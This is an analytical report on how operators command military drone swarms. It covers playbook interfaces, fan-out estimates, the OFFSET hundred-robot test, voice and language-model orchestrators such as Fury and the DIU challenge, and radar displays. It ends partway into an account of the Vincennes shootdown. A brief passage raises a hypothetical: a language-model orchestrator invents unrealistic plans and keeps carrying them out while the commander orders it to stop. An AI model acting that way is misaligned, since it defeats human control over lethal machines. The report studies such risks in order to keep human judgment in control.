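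Miller's group tried priorities in a system that allocated scarce battlefield radio capacity according to a commander's guidance. The commander scores in advance how good or bad various outcomes would be, and the software compares its options by adding up the scores. This suits orders that have to cover situations nobody can foresee. For weapons, though, someone would have to score an outcome like "tank destroyed, clinic damaged", and the operator on duty might never see that score.

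*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance* (2005) reports three early experiments on play-calling. People supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. They could use plays, steer the robots from point to point, or mix the two. The results gave initial support for this type of interface. The game was very different from a battlefield, but it did have an opponent, which many laboratory tasks lack.

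### What the Air Force experiments found

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built play-calling into a control station named IMPACT, from which one person directs air, ground and sea vehicles to defend a simulated base. When the operator calls a play to watch a building, one piece of software recommends a vehicle, based on things like travel time and fuel. Another calculates a route around no-fly zones. A third monitors progress and alerts the operator if the vehicle will be late. (The laboratory also used IMPACT to test how much of its reasoning the software should display.)

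Operators can call plays quickly, so they soon have many under way and have to remember what they asked for. The laboratory added a window that listed tasks by priority, with an icon for each. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes a study in which 24 participants used the window, half with a human teammate and half with an automated one. They rated it between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5 on look, icons, priorities and clarity about what to do next.

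The operators also complained that they had to open a task to see how much of it was finished. They wanted a more obvious link between a task and the plays they had called for it, and they wanted to see at a glance who was doing what. The redesign puts a progress bar under each icon, gives a task and its plays the same color, and sorts tasks into columns by person. All these complaints are about what Norman calls evaluation, since the operators found it easy enough to give an order but harder to see what happened after they gave it. The ratings are only opinions, and the laboratory had not yet tested whether people worked better with the new version.

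Earlier experiments at the laboratory did measure performance. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarizes several that used simulated drones. They varied how much of a task the software did, which is the choice users make with a playbook, but they did not test play-calling itself.

In one experiment, participants planned routes for one or three drones. More automation made them slower because the software sometimes gave bad advice and they spent time checking it, as a careful operator should. Automating a task may therefore not save any time if the person still has to answer for the result.

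In another study, participants first assigned new tasks to drones and then changed the drones' routes. They finished both jobs faster when the software did a similar share of each than when one was highly automated and the other mostly manual. The participants hadn't been very busy, so the researchers ran a follow-up with more and harder tasks, and participants again did worse when the levels of automation differed. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to mode errors, in which operators lose track of how much the software is doing.

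This is awkward for the playbook idea, because its main attraction is that the operator can specify one step and leave the next to the machine, which produces the sort of mixture that caused trouble. But the experimenters chose that mixture, and operators who picked their own settings a minute ago may remember them better. That advantage may be gone an hour later, or when someone else takes over the console.

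A third experiment compared two ways of switching an operator's view between the cameras of two distant drones. The display either cut straight to the new picture or appeared to fly up, cross over and descend. The flying transition helped people move the new camera correctly. The results suggested that operators should control the high-altitude part themselves, looking around before they descend, though Ruff and Calhoun think a longer automatic pause might work as well.

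### Marking targets in Ukraine

The systems that Ukrainian forces use leave the operator with fewer decisions than a playbook does. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 Economist article published in The Straits Times, describes several of these systems.

Pasika, made by the Lviv company Sine Engineering, handles navigation and communication for small attack drones. The operator chooses an area but does none of the flying. The drones navigate there on their own and circle, communicating with each other by radio, until the operator identifies targets and orders them to strike. A National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud credits Pasika with stopping massed assaults that might have moved too fast for drones flown one at a time.

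One operator using software from another Ukrainian company, Swarmer, found a target with a scout drone, and two bomber drones then attacked it automatically. Swarmer reportedly first succeeded with this three-drone group in September 2025, and it has since tested groups of up to 25.

Nemyx, from the American company Auterion, asks even less of the operator, who selects a target and leaves the rest to the software. The drones attack in order of priority, and if one is lost, another takes over its target. Auterion has sent Ukraine tens of thousands of the onboard computers that Nemyx runs on, and Ukrainian forces may already be using the swarming software too. The Defense Department showed it working in a video in January 2026. Software like this, which turns an operator's general order into tasks for several machines, is an orchestrator. (The department also wants orchestrators that accept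 orders in ordinary language, the aim of its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator project.)

Under the US definitions, Pasika and Nemyx look semi-autonomous as the article describes them, because a person selects the targets. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, wants drones that find and identify targets themselves, which would probably make them autonomous weapon systems. The operator might then choose only the area.

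Even when a person picks every target, the software's rules for assigning drones to them are also settings. The rule "if a drone is lost, send another" is a substitute for the goal "make sure this target is destroyed". Suppose the first drone hits an armored vehicle and the crew climbs out with their hands up. If the software records that the drone was lost but not that it hit, it may send a second one. The operator would need to see the result of the first strike and have time to call off the second, which a swarm striking in quick succession may not allow.

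Coordination rules can also fail on their own. Russia's V2U attack drones have wings of different colors so that each can tell which drone is ahead of it in the queue for targets. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over that target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may act out of turn and lead the drones behind it to do the same.

Most of these accounts come from manufacturers, so they are better evidence of how the systems are meant to work than of how often they work that way. The numbers of drones involved are still small. Some Ukrainian analysts think that mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, mainly because it is hard to keep so many drones in radio contact with each other. Russian commentators described strikes by 300 to 400 Ukrainian drones on a narrow front on March 13, 2026, but it isn't known whether the drones used swarming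 software.

### How many machines one person can direct

Staffing gives armies a strong reason to want swarms. According to The Straits Times, even the smallest drone can take up to six people to control and maintain, unless it flies a preset path. In the early 2000s, researchers at Brigham Young University proposed a simple way to estimate fan-out, the number of machines one operator can direct effectively at once.

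The estimate uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can work by itself before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use it as a measure of a robot's autonomy. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring the machine back up to that level. Then:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

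If a drone can operate alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, its operator can attend to five others in the meantime, so the fan-out is 50 ÷ 10 + 1 = 6.

This assumes an ideal operator. Six drones that each need 10 seconds of attention every minute leave no time to think about anything else. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. On that basis, four drones would be the limit.

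Cummings and Mitchell also point out that machines have to wait. Two drones may need help at the same moment, and a person can solve only one difficult problem at a time, so one of them queues. Or a drone may need help without the operator noticing. They add both delays to the time each machine needs:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 10 seconds on average, the fan-out is 50 ÷ 20 + 1 = 3.5. Rounding down, an operator can direct three drones instead of the six possible without the delay.

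To see how large the delays are in practice, they had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defenses. The participants had to keep the drones on schedule, change the plans when something unexpected happened, and answer questions from a commander. There were four versions of the scheduling display, and three people used each one:

- a table of text
- a timeline of each drone's schedule
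- the timeline with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them
- the timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator had 30 seconds to veto

Operators' failure to notice that a drone needed attention caused 63 percent of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones. Accounting for the delays reduced the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display.

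The display with suggestions backfired because its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, lost track of the drones and ended up with long queues in the harder sessions. Only three people used each display, so one or two unusual participants could have produced this result, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalizing from their numbers. But the failure is plausible, since any feature that people can keep adjusting takes their attention away from other tasks.

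The version with automatic firing had the smallest reduction, 36 percent. It works like Patriot's automatic mode, which fires if the operator does nothing. One weakness of fan-out as a measure for weapons is that it can be high even if the operator never looks at a target. Approving an attack by inaction takes no interaction time, so it raises fan-out, as would any other change that gives the operator less to think about.

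Other estimates vary a lot. Olsen and Wood developed the equation further in *Fan-out*. Their user studies, as summarized in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), found that adding robots brought diminishing returns beyond about eight. Olsen and Wood expected this number to depend heavily on the task, and the 2014 paper found no such plateau for some tasks.

*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* concludes from mathematics and simulation that the largest team a person can manage is always at least as big as the basic fan-out estimate. This seems to contradict Cummings and Mitchell, but the two are probably counting different things. A robot waiting in a queue takes up none of the operator's time, so a larger team can get more done overall if some robots are allowed to sit idle. That may be acceptable for robots surveying a field, but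 it is less so for an armed drone that has a few minutes of battery left or is about to attack the wrong target.

Neglect time also mixes up how long a robot can manage alone with how long its operator believes it can. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that separates the two. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and the actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate. In the paper's experiment, the two most common older models both overestimated how many robots an operator could handle.

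In the example above, an operator who doesn't trust the drones and checks each one after 20 seconds instead of 50 would manage only three by the basic formula. If the operator trusts them for too long, a drone that needs help after 50 seconds waits until somebody looks. An interface can therefore increase fan-out without any improvement in the machines, by giving operators an accurate idea of when each one will need attention.

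### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest field test with published workload data is OFFSET, a program run by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can.

Their team, led by the company Raytheon BBN, took small drones and wheeled robots to an Army training town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The robots had to search buildings, find an important target and secure it, while simulated enemies and explosives disabled them. SIFT, Miller's company, helped build the interface, which clearly resembles a playbook. Adams, a professor at Oregon State University, told The Engineer that the commander can select a play and make minor adjustments to it.

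The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and stood over a three-dimensional model of the town, in a room with no view of the robots. Before a mission, the team prepared a plan and tested it in simulation. During the mission, the commander launched each stage of the plan and added orders, such as searching the outside of a particular building. The commander could choose specific robots or a group for a job, or leave the choice to the dispatcher, which picked suitable robots nearby.

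The researchers tested whether all this overwhelmed the commander. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while microphones picked up speech and background noise. Every five seconds, software combined these readings into a workload score, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Two commanders took turns over 12 shifts. Rain moved four of the shifts indoors, where all the robots were simulated. About 3 percent of the 12,181 usable scores reached the overload level.

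The exceptions are more informative than the average. On a day when important visitors were watching, the commander launched everything at once and then tried to clear the resulting traffic jam over the launch area. During those 35 minutes, 16 percent of the scores showed overload. The longest unbroken overload lasted a little over four minutes and came the next day, when the network kept failing. Later in that shift some of the drones began falling, possibly because of strong gusts, and the commander couldn't order the others home until position data returned to the display.

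Both commanders said that selecting individual robots tired them. In one early shift, the dispatcher assigned both real and simulated drones, so a commander had to select the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew near the real ones. The commander's intention was simple, "launch only the simulated drones", but the automatic assignment did not allow for it. At another point, the position data was half a minute or more behind. "We were flying blind," the commander said afterward, though they had kept giving orders.

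IEEE Spectrum, reporting on a later journal paper from the project, wrote that people can "single-handedly and effectively manage" more than 100 such vehicles. That is too strong, for several reasons:

- **Who took part.** The two commanders had helped to develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017. Ordinary soldiers would start with far less practice.
- **How many people it took.** Others set up the robots, changed batteries, watched for safety, ran the dispatcher and told the commander what to do next.
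- **How many robots.** On the visitors' day the commander sent out 74 different physical robots in the first 35 minutes, and the total reached 103 only with the help of simulated ones. In the biggest shift, two commanders shared the work.
- **What the researchers measured.** They had no eye tracker that fitted under the headset, so they filled in visual workload with an average from a model of someone supervising a single drone. A moment of visual overload could not show up. The noise meter also kept failing.
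- **What counted as normal.** The scores include quiet stretches. Network faults kept nearly all the physical robots on the ground for the first hour and a half of one two-hour shift.

The biggest limit on applying this work to weapons is how the robots identified their targets. Printed square codes, similar to QR codes, stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, and a robot that read a code looked up what it meant, so nobody had to judge whether a blurry figure was carrying a rifle or a shovel. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic recognition could increase the workload, because it would make errors and the display would have to show how confident the system was. In earlier exercises, they found live video of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the robots often lost contact.

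OFFSET is good evidence that one trained person can launch, direct and recover scores of robots with the help of a prepared plan. It did not test whether that person could make a considered decision about each use of force. Low workload doesn't show that they could, because a commander who has delegated all the decisions may also have a low workload.

Choosing what to show raises the same issue. The OFFSET display showed the commander only the objects it ranked as most relevant and hid most of what the robots found, though the commander could bring back the rest. With so many robots, some filtering is unavoidable. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of research on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) argues that these choices are moral because they affect what operators can notice and care about. Longo ran no experiment, but if a filter ranks enemies above civilians,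 the commander may not find out that a family has entered the box.

Workload scores may also help relieve overload as it happens. In laboratory tests, software built by Adams and colleagues detected overload in real time and moved tasks from the person to the machine. Longo's review comes from a Dutch project that is developing something similar for swarms. Such a system would smooth out the workload peaks that the OFFSET commanders experienced. But it would also change the machine's level of autonomy without a command from the operator, at the moment when the operator is least able to notice. Similar uncommanded changes in modern cockpits have surprised experienced pilots. Longo wants designers to judge these systems by whether operators can still exercise moral judgment, as well as by performance. For a weapon, a simple start would be to let the software take over navigation and battery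 changes when the operator is overloaded, but never the selection of targets.

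## Commands in ordinary language

Buttons, map boxes and plays all require the operator to learn the machine's terms. Several armies and companies now want soldiers to be able to say or type an order much as they would give it to another soldier. Large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, have made this practical because they can handle phrasing that no programmer anticipated. But they can't recover information the order never contained, and spoken orders leave out a great deal.

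### From a sentence to a flight path

Suppose an operator tells a small group of camera drones at 3 a.m. to "watch the road north of the bridge and report vehicles until six". A typical system would recognize the speech, interpret the words, fill in missing details, make a plan, check it against limits, ask the operator to confirm it, and carry it out.

When speech recognition turns a spoken command into text, engine noise or a clipped radio transmission can remove a word, and the software tends to put something plausible in its place. In the US Army, "Six" is radio shorthand for a unit's commander. If "report vehicles until six" is transcribed as "report vehicles to Six", the order still makes sense but no longer has an end time. This error is more dangerous than a garbled transcript, which somebody would notice.

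A language model then turns the text into a structured request, with entries for the task, the place, the things to look for and the finishing time. "The road north of the bridge" is ambiguous, since it could mean the highway that crosses the bridge and continues north, or a farm road that runs east to west on the far side. Anyone who attended the mission briefing would know which road was meant, but the model can use the briefing only if someone has supplied it.

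The order also leaves out details that the drones need, so the software has to choose them or ask.

| What the order leaves open | What the software might choose | What the operator meant |
|---|---|---|
| Which road | The farm road | The highway |
| Which vehicles | Trucks and armored vehicles | Anything with an engine, including motorcycles |
| How to report | A list at the end | A message for each vehicle as it appears |
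| Which six | 6:00 UTC, the software's standard time | 6:00 local time |
| What happens at six | The drone starts for home | The drone is already gone, because artillery opens fire at six |
| What to do if contact is lost | Return home | Stay and record, because the video will still be useful |

None of the choices in the middle column is stupid, and a new soldier might make some of them too. But an operator can easily miss what a spoken order leaves out, because the order sounds complete. A form with an empty box for "if contact is lost" reminds the operator to think about it.

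The software then has to plan the flights. If each drone can fly for 40 minutes, three hours of watching takes at least five flights, scheduled so that each drone arrives before the previous one leaves. A language model can get this wrong by relying on a drone that is out of service or a camera that the drone doesn't carry. Designers can avoid much of this by leaving routes and timings to ordinary planning software, as the Air Force's IMPACT station does.

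Ordinary software can also do the check against limits by comparing the plan with the drones' fuel, the no-fly zones and the area the unit may use. It would reject a route through a no-fly zone but accept the farm road, because flying there is possible and allowed. The check is even less useful when the limit comes from the same misreading as the plan. If the system misreads "six" as 6:00 UTC, the software will check the schedule against that time and find no error.

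If the operator confirms the plan, the software converts it into commands for each drone. Different makes need different formats, and a height in feet sent to a drone that works in meters would put it more than three times too high. The plan may also change after approval, for instance when a drone breaks down, and the operator won't find out if the link is down.

Small error rates add up along the chain. Suppose that recognition, interpretation, filling in unstated details and planning each go right 98% of the time, and that the errors are independent. Then all four go right about 92% of the time (0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92), so about eight orders in every 100 would contain a mistake when they reach the operator for confirmation, which is the last chance to catch it before a machine acts. These rates are invented, and real ones depend on the noise, the model and how much the operator leaves unsaid.

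### Reading back the plan

Soldiers and pilots already repeat instructions to catch errors, and a console could do the same by showing the words it recognized. The operator could then spot "to Six" as a phrase they never used. The display would not reveal the mistake about the farm road, because it would show exactly what the operator said.

The deadliest accident in aviation history involved a readback that repeated the route but did not make clear what the crew was about to do. On March 27, 1977, a KLM crew on a foggy runway in Tenerife received a route to fly after takeoff, but no permission to take off. The first officer read the route back and added a few words that the controller heard as "we are now at takeoff". The controller took this to mean that the plane was waiting in position, but it was already rolling. Two radio calls that might have exposed the misunderstanding blocked each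 other out. The plane hit a Pan Am jumbo jet that was still on the runway, and 583 people died.

A readback of the interpreted plan does make this clear. For the surveillance order, the screen might show a map with the farm road in yellow, an end time of "09:00 local", and the words "trucks and armored vehicles only" and "return home after two minutes without contact". An operator who meant the highway would see the wrong road in yellow. If local time is three hours ahead of UTC, an operator who meant 09:00 UTC would also see that the end time is wrong.

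A readback works only if it comes from the same data the drones will receive. If a language model writes a fresh summary of its plan, it could write "highway" when the coordinates follow the farm road. Drawing the route from the coordinates prevents this mismatch.

A readback that lists every choice would take as long to check as a menu takes to fill in, and operators who see one on every order may start approving without reading. A short readback leaves out some of the choices. One compromise is to show which details the operator gave and which the software supplied, so that the operator can check the software's guesses first.

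Software can also ask a question before it makes a plan, but it needs a rule for when to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents one for household and warehouse-style robots. In its example, a robot has to put "the bowl" in a microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model lists possible actions and gives each a confidence score. The robot keeps every action that scores above a threshold. It acts if only one is left and asks a person if there are several.

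Designers set the threshold using practice cases in which people have already marked the right action. To be right 95 percent of the time, they choose a value that the right action scores above in about 95 percent of those cases, with a small correction for sample size. For the surveillance order, the model might score the highway 0.55, the farm road 0.40 and a forest track 0.05. With a threshold of 0.2, two roads remain and the software asks the operator which one. With a threshold of 0.5, only the highway remains, and the software sends the drones there without asking.

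This method is attractive because its mathematical guarantee holds even if the model's confidence scores are poor. Bad scores just lead to more questions. But the guarantee holds only if new orders resemble the practice cases. War changes faster than anyone can collect practice cases, and an enemy will try to create situations that the designers did not include. The guarantee is also an average, so the software could reach the promised 95 percent overall while handling rare, urgent orders badly.

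### The US orchestrator challenge

The largest public attempt to build this kind of interface is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator prize challenge. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US Defense Department, launched it on January 13, 2026, with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The announcement from DIU (2026) offers up to $100 million in awards for software that turns a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution". Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the autonomous warfare group, wanted people to give commands in plain language that states "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus.

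The organizers divided the work into rounds of increasing difficulty. Companies could enter only before the first round, and any that failed a round were eliminated. Applications closed on January 25, and entrants had to be ready to start testing within ten days of being chosen. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* reported that the later rounds would follow over about six months.

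The guidance for companies includes sample orders. One is to "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", a diagonal formation, which leaves little to interpret except the spacing. Another is to "hold position, conserve battery, and wait for further tasking" unless a threat crosses a line called Bravo. This order is much harder to interpret. A hovering drone uses its battery to hold position, so the software has to prioritize one instruction over the other, perhaps by landing. It also has to determine what counts as a threat. The order specifies when the craft should stop waiting but not what they should do then. They could report the threat, follow it, retreat or, if they are armed, attack. A human crew would rely on its rules of engagement and its sense of what the commander wanted.

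The guidance does address lost contact. The orchestrator must work with an unreliable connection and show operators realistically what communication is available and how the machines will behave, "preventing false assumptions of control". This is one of the best requirements in the document, because the Nogales and McCain crews both acted on false assumptions about which controls were connected to what.

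According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, evaluators tested the entries live and judged whether they reduced operators' workload and could integrate different kinds of vehicle. These are reasonable criteria, but an entry could meet them and still misread orders. In a short trial, an operator who never notices that the drones are on the wrong road might even report a low workload. Counting misread orders, and how many of them operators caught before approving the plan, would better measure how well an entry conveys intent.

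On November 19, 2026, the department announced that it had advanced the program without ending the challenge. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the department will publish the results when the challenge is complete. At the time of the announcement, the original six months had passed and there were still no public results for comparing the entries.

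CNews' *В России создано ПО для голосового управления группой БПЛА*, a Russian technology report, cites Bloomberg as reporting that SpaceX, xAI, OpenAI and Palantir took part. It adds that Google withdrew after an internal ethics review, though Google said the reason was a lack of resources.

### Fury, Avalon, Anura and a Russian system

Scout AI, a California company founded in 2024, showed its Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator in February 2026. In the company's video, a commander gives Fury an objective, and the software directs a ground vehicle and several drones to find and destroy a target vehicle. According to Scout AI's press release (2026), Fury first draws up a plan, which the commander must approve. It then gives each machine a task, monitors progress, changes the plan as the situation changes and assesses the damage at the end. The company also says Fury enforces limits on timing,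 priorities and authority across the fleet.

Scout AI does not say whether a changed plan needs new approval. This matters because, according to the company, Fury redirects the other machines and arranges the next steps by itself once a drone has found the target. If the commander approved "search the valley and strike the vehicle", the changes might fall within that approval. But if they approved a particular route, time and direction of attack, Fury may carry out a different plan from the one they read.

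Engineers usually write a separate link for each make of drone, but Fury's language model works from the drone's technical documents to produce commands in the right format. This could save months of work, but it adds another way for an order to go wrong. The model could misinterpret a manual, and the commander would not see the error in the plan.

New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* gives "find the red vehicle" as an example of an order that Fury can work out for itself, sending other drones to scout if necessary. The article also raises the possibility that such systems might invent plans "detached from reality" and keep carrying them out while the commander shouts at them to stop. A sensible precaution is to bypass the language model for the stop command, using a button or a fixed word that ordinary software recognizes.

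In Australia, the arms company Rheinmetall and a Sydney startup, Breaker, are adding voice control to the Boxer, an eight-wheeled armored vehicle, under an agreement they announced on October 6, 2026. *Human machine teaming for Boxers* (Australian Defence Magazine, 2026) reports the companies' account of an earlier, undated demonstration in which one crew member with less than 30 minutes of training commanded a swarm of drones through the vehicle's normal headset while doing their usual job.

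The companies don't say how many drones there were, what orders the crew member gave or how many of those orders the software got wrong. EX2's *Breaker wins Aus$9M to tackle UxV ‘operator bottleneck’*, written before the October announcement, quotes a Rheinmetall manager describing a Boxer demonstration in which operators sent a single drone ahead to scout. This may or may not be the same event. A Polish report, Spider's Web's *Mówi do czołgu, a w niebo leci rój. Tak wygląda nowa wojna*, points out that the companies mainly demonstrated a way of giving commands rather than a finished armed swarm. According to Defense News' *New human-machine interface will help Boxer punch above its weight* (2026), the partners plan another twelve months of development, with trials in mid-2027.

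Breaker's software, Avalon, runs on each robot, and the company says the robots can keep making decisions when an enemy jams the radio. Anura, from the American company Primordial Labs, instead processes speech on equipment next to the user, according to Spider's Web's *Abrams dostanie głos. Załoga będzie wydawać rozkazy dronom* (2026). The user can order a drone to follow a vehicle from a certain direction and at a certain distance. Primordial Labs and General Dynamics plan to put Anura in the Abrams tank and other vehicles, a partnership Szondy (2026) reported in October in *If I could talk to the Main Battle Tank*.

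Where software interprets an order affects what the operator can check. Software in the tank can show the crew the plan on a map before any drone receives it. Software on the drone has to send its plan back by radio, probably as a short spoken reply, which can't show the plan on a map. If several robots each interpret the same sentence, they could also reach different answers. But a robot that has the whole order may deal better with a lost link than one that received only a list of waypoints. If the order included "report vehicles", for example, the robot could store its reports and send them later.

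The Russian system that CNews describes, citing the state news agency TASS, follows a more cautious sequence. The operator speaks or types an order, and the software checks whether the machines can carry it out, divides the mission among several air or ground robots, and waits for the operator's manual confirmation. The operator can follow the robots' progress, end the mission or set new goals. This account comes from a representative of the developer, which TASS does not name, and omits what the operator sees before confirming. The operator could catch a misreading if the screen shows the full plan, but would have little basis for refusing if it shows only the original order and a button.

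### Describing a target

An operator who taps a tank on a video feed shows the software which tank they mean, while one who says "destroy the red truck by the barn" gives a description that the software has to match to an object. If a second red truck parks by the barn before the drone arrives, the software chooses between them.

This matters for the US definitions, which depend on whether an operator selected the target. It isn't obvious how precise a description must be to count as a selection. An operator who says "the red truck by the barn" while watching live video with one red truck in it has probably selected a target. "Any trucks north of the river" is probably too broad to count, and a drone that attacked on that order without asking again would be an autonomous weapon system. The operator can go from the first kind of order to the second without any change in the software, and no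 switch shows which kind of weapon they are now using.

Descriptions of the systems can be just as ambiguous. In the Defense Department's January 2026 video of a small swarm, the narrator said that the lead drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, whose software coordinated the swarm, told Breaking Defense that a person had designated the targets. Both could be true if the drone was finding targets that the operator had already marked, but a viewer of the video would not know that.

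The question will become more pressing as language control moves closer to weapons. Scout AI intends Fury to be used first for logistics and "soon for autonomous weapons", according to a TechCrunch report excerpted by OODA Loop. Breaker's co-founder Michael Irwin told Defense News that crews could one day control a Boxer itself by voice, for instance by asking the turret to keep watch in a certain direction. He called this technically feasible but said there were "a whole lot of cultural barriers" to overcome first.

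### Plain language or menus

Letting operators give commands in plain language has strong practical advantages. Most people talk faster than they type, and troops in combat want their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings. If any soldier can direct a drone after half an hour's instruction, an army doesn't need a specialist for each one, which raises fan-out. Language can also express conditions that a menu's designers never thought of. Miller's prototype had no way to enter "do not fly through this valley", an instruction that an operator could say aloud.

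Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, in *Manual versus Speech Input for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control Station Operations* (2003), had pilots fly a simulated drone while entering data by speech or by hand. With speech, the pilots entered data in about 40 percent less time, made fewer mistakes and flew better. However, speech systems of that era worked with set phrases, and the pilots knew which setting they wanted. The result shows that speaking a menu choice can work better than pressing buttons for it, but it provides little evidence about orders whose meaning the software has to work out.

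The evidence on workload is thinner. Researchers at the University of Michigan ARC, an automotive research center, have proposed using a language model to help one person direct ten or more vehicles, partly to reduce mental effort. The Boxer demonstration also suggests a reduction in effort, but it didn't compare speech with a map and menus, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from speech. Software that plans routes and assigns drones would save effort whether the order came by voice or touch. Reducing effort also has a drawback, because filling in a form makes the operator think about the end time and the lost-contact rule.

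Menus show what a system can do more clearly than a language interface does. An operator can see four target types listed on a menu, but with only a microphone has to remember or guess them, and a fluent reply may suggest abilities that the drone lacks. A menu choice also has the same effect every time until somebody changes the software, whereas a language model may interpret the same request differently depending on its wording and what came before it. This makes training harder, since practice teaches the operator less about what will happen next time. Investigators would also find it easier to reconstruct an accident from a log of menu choices than from a sentence and its context.

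These arguments mostly favor combining speech with menus. The operator could speak the surveillance order and see it appear as a filled-in form beside a map, with the values the software inferred in a different color. Changing "6:00 UTC" to local time would take one tap. The DIU challenge allows for this, since it calls for touch as well as voice and text. This keeps the speed of speech and most of the visible limits of a menu, but it gives up some of the hands-free advantage, and a tank commander watching for the enemy may not look down at the form.

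After the Tenerife runway collision, international aviation practice reserved the word "takeoff" for giving or canceling permission to take off, and controllers and pilots say "departure" everywhere else. Weapon interfaces could be similarly strict about commands to attack. An operator might describe a search in any words, but authorizing an attack would require one fixed phrase or a physical switch, with the target marked on the screen.

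## Sensors and the screens that show their data

An operator who marks a target on a screen is marking a symbol that software has drawn from sensor data. If the symbol is wrong, or the operator misunderstands it, a clear order can still lead to an attack on the wrong target. Military crews have shot down airliners after both kinds of error. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing 290 people, although the ship's radar had tracked the aircraft accurately. In 2020 an Iranian missile crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, killing 176. According to Iran, the crew's equipment showed the aircraft flying in the wrong direction.

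### From echo to belief

A warship's radar measures the distance to an airliner by sending out a pulse and timing the echo. Radio waves travel about 300,000 kilometers a second, so an echo that arrives after 500 microseconds has made a round trip of 150 kilometers, which puts the airliner 75 kilometers away. The direction of the beam gives the aircraft's bearing and its angle above the horizon, and software calculates the altitude from that angle and the distance. At this distance, an error of half a degree in the angle would shift the altitude by about 650 meters (75,000 × sin 0.5°), or more than 2,000 feet. A console that displays "9,000 feet" doesn't show this margin of error.

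The software also drops echoes below a certain strength, and from then on an echo that barely passed looks the same as a strong one. It joins successive echoes into a track, a continuous record of one object with a number, a course and a speed. When the radar misses the aircraft for a few seconds, the software usually extends the track along its last known course, so the symbol keeps moving without new radar data. An airliner at 380 knots covers more than two kilometers in 12 seconds. If it turns during a gap that long, the screen won't show the turn.

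The track still needs an identity, which radar often can't supply. The radar operators on the Vincennes couldn't tell a large aircraft from a small one. The crew or the software therefore uses other evidence, such as friend-or-foe replies, airline schedules, air corridors, the aircraft's own radar emissions and its response to radio calls. These can conflict, but the result, as on the Patriot scope, is a single label that can't show "two signs of an airliner and one of a fighter".

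The screen then shows the label as a shape, usually with a short line for speed and direction. From this symbol, the operator forms a belief about a real aircraft. Longo describes what operators see as "already filtered, fused, scored and prioritised". This filtering is dangerous when it discards a detail that would have changed the operator's decision.

### Three levels of situation awareness

In a 1995 paper, the engineer Mica Endsley gave the standard account of situation awareness, which is what the operator is trying to achieve. It has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. The operator first has to notice that the airliner is at 9,000 feet and climbing, then combine the climb with the civil transponder code and the air corridor to understand that this is a passenger flight. Finally, the operator has to anticipate that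 it will keep climbing and pass overhead.

A mistake at the first level usually causes mistakes at the other two. When Endsley and Debra Jones sorted errors from aviation incident reports by level in 1996, about three-quarters were failures to perceive information, often because it was missing or hard to see.

The psychologist John Flach pointed out in 1995 that explanations based on situation awareness easily become circular. A crew's mistake is blamed on its loss of situation awareness, but the only evidence for that loss is the mistake. Investigators can avoid this by identifying the fact the operator lacked and the step at which it was lost. Endsley's levels describe awareness of the world, not of the display, so an operator can read a screen correctly and still not know what is in the sky.

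### What the Vincennes recorded and what its crew reported

On the morning of July 3, 1988, the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The ship's Aegis system linked a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. At 10:17 local time, an Airbus bound for Dubai took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the Vincennes hit it.

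Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry behind the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which relies heavily on the ship's data tapes. The tapes recorded what the radar measured second by second and which buttons many of the operators pressed. They did not record the console actions of the captain and the two senior officers beside him, so nobody can establish what they looked at.

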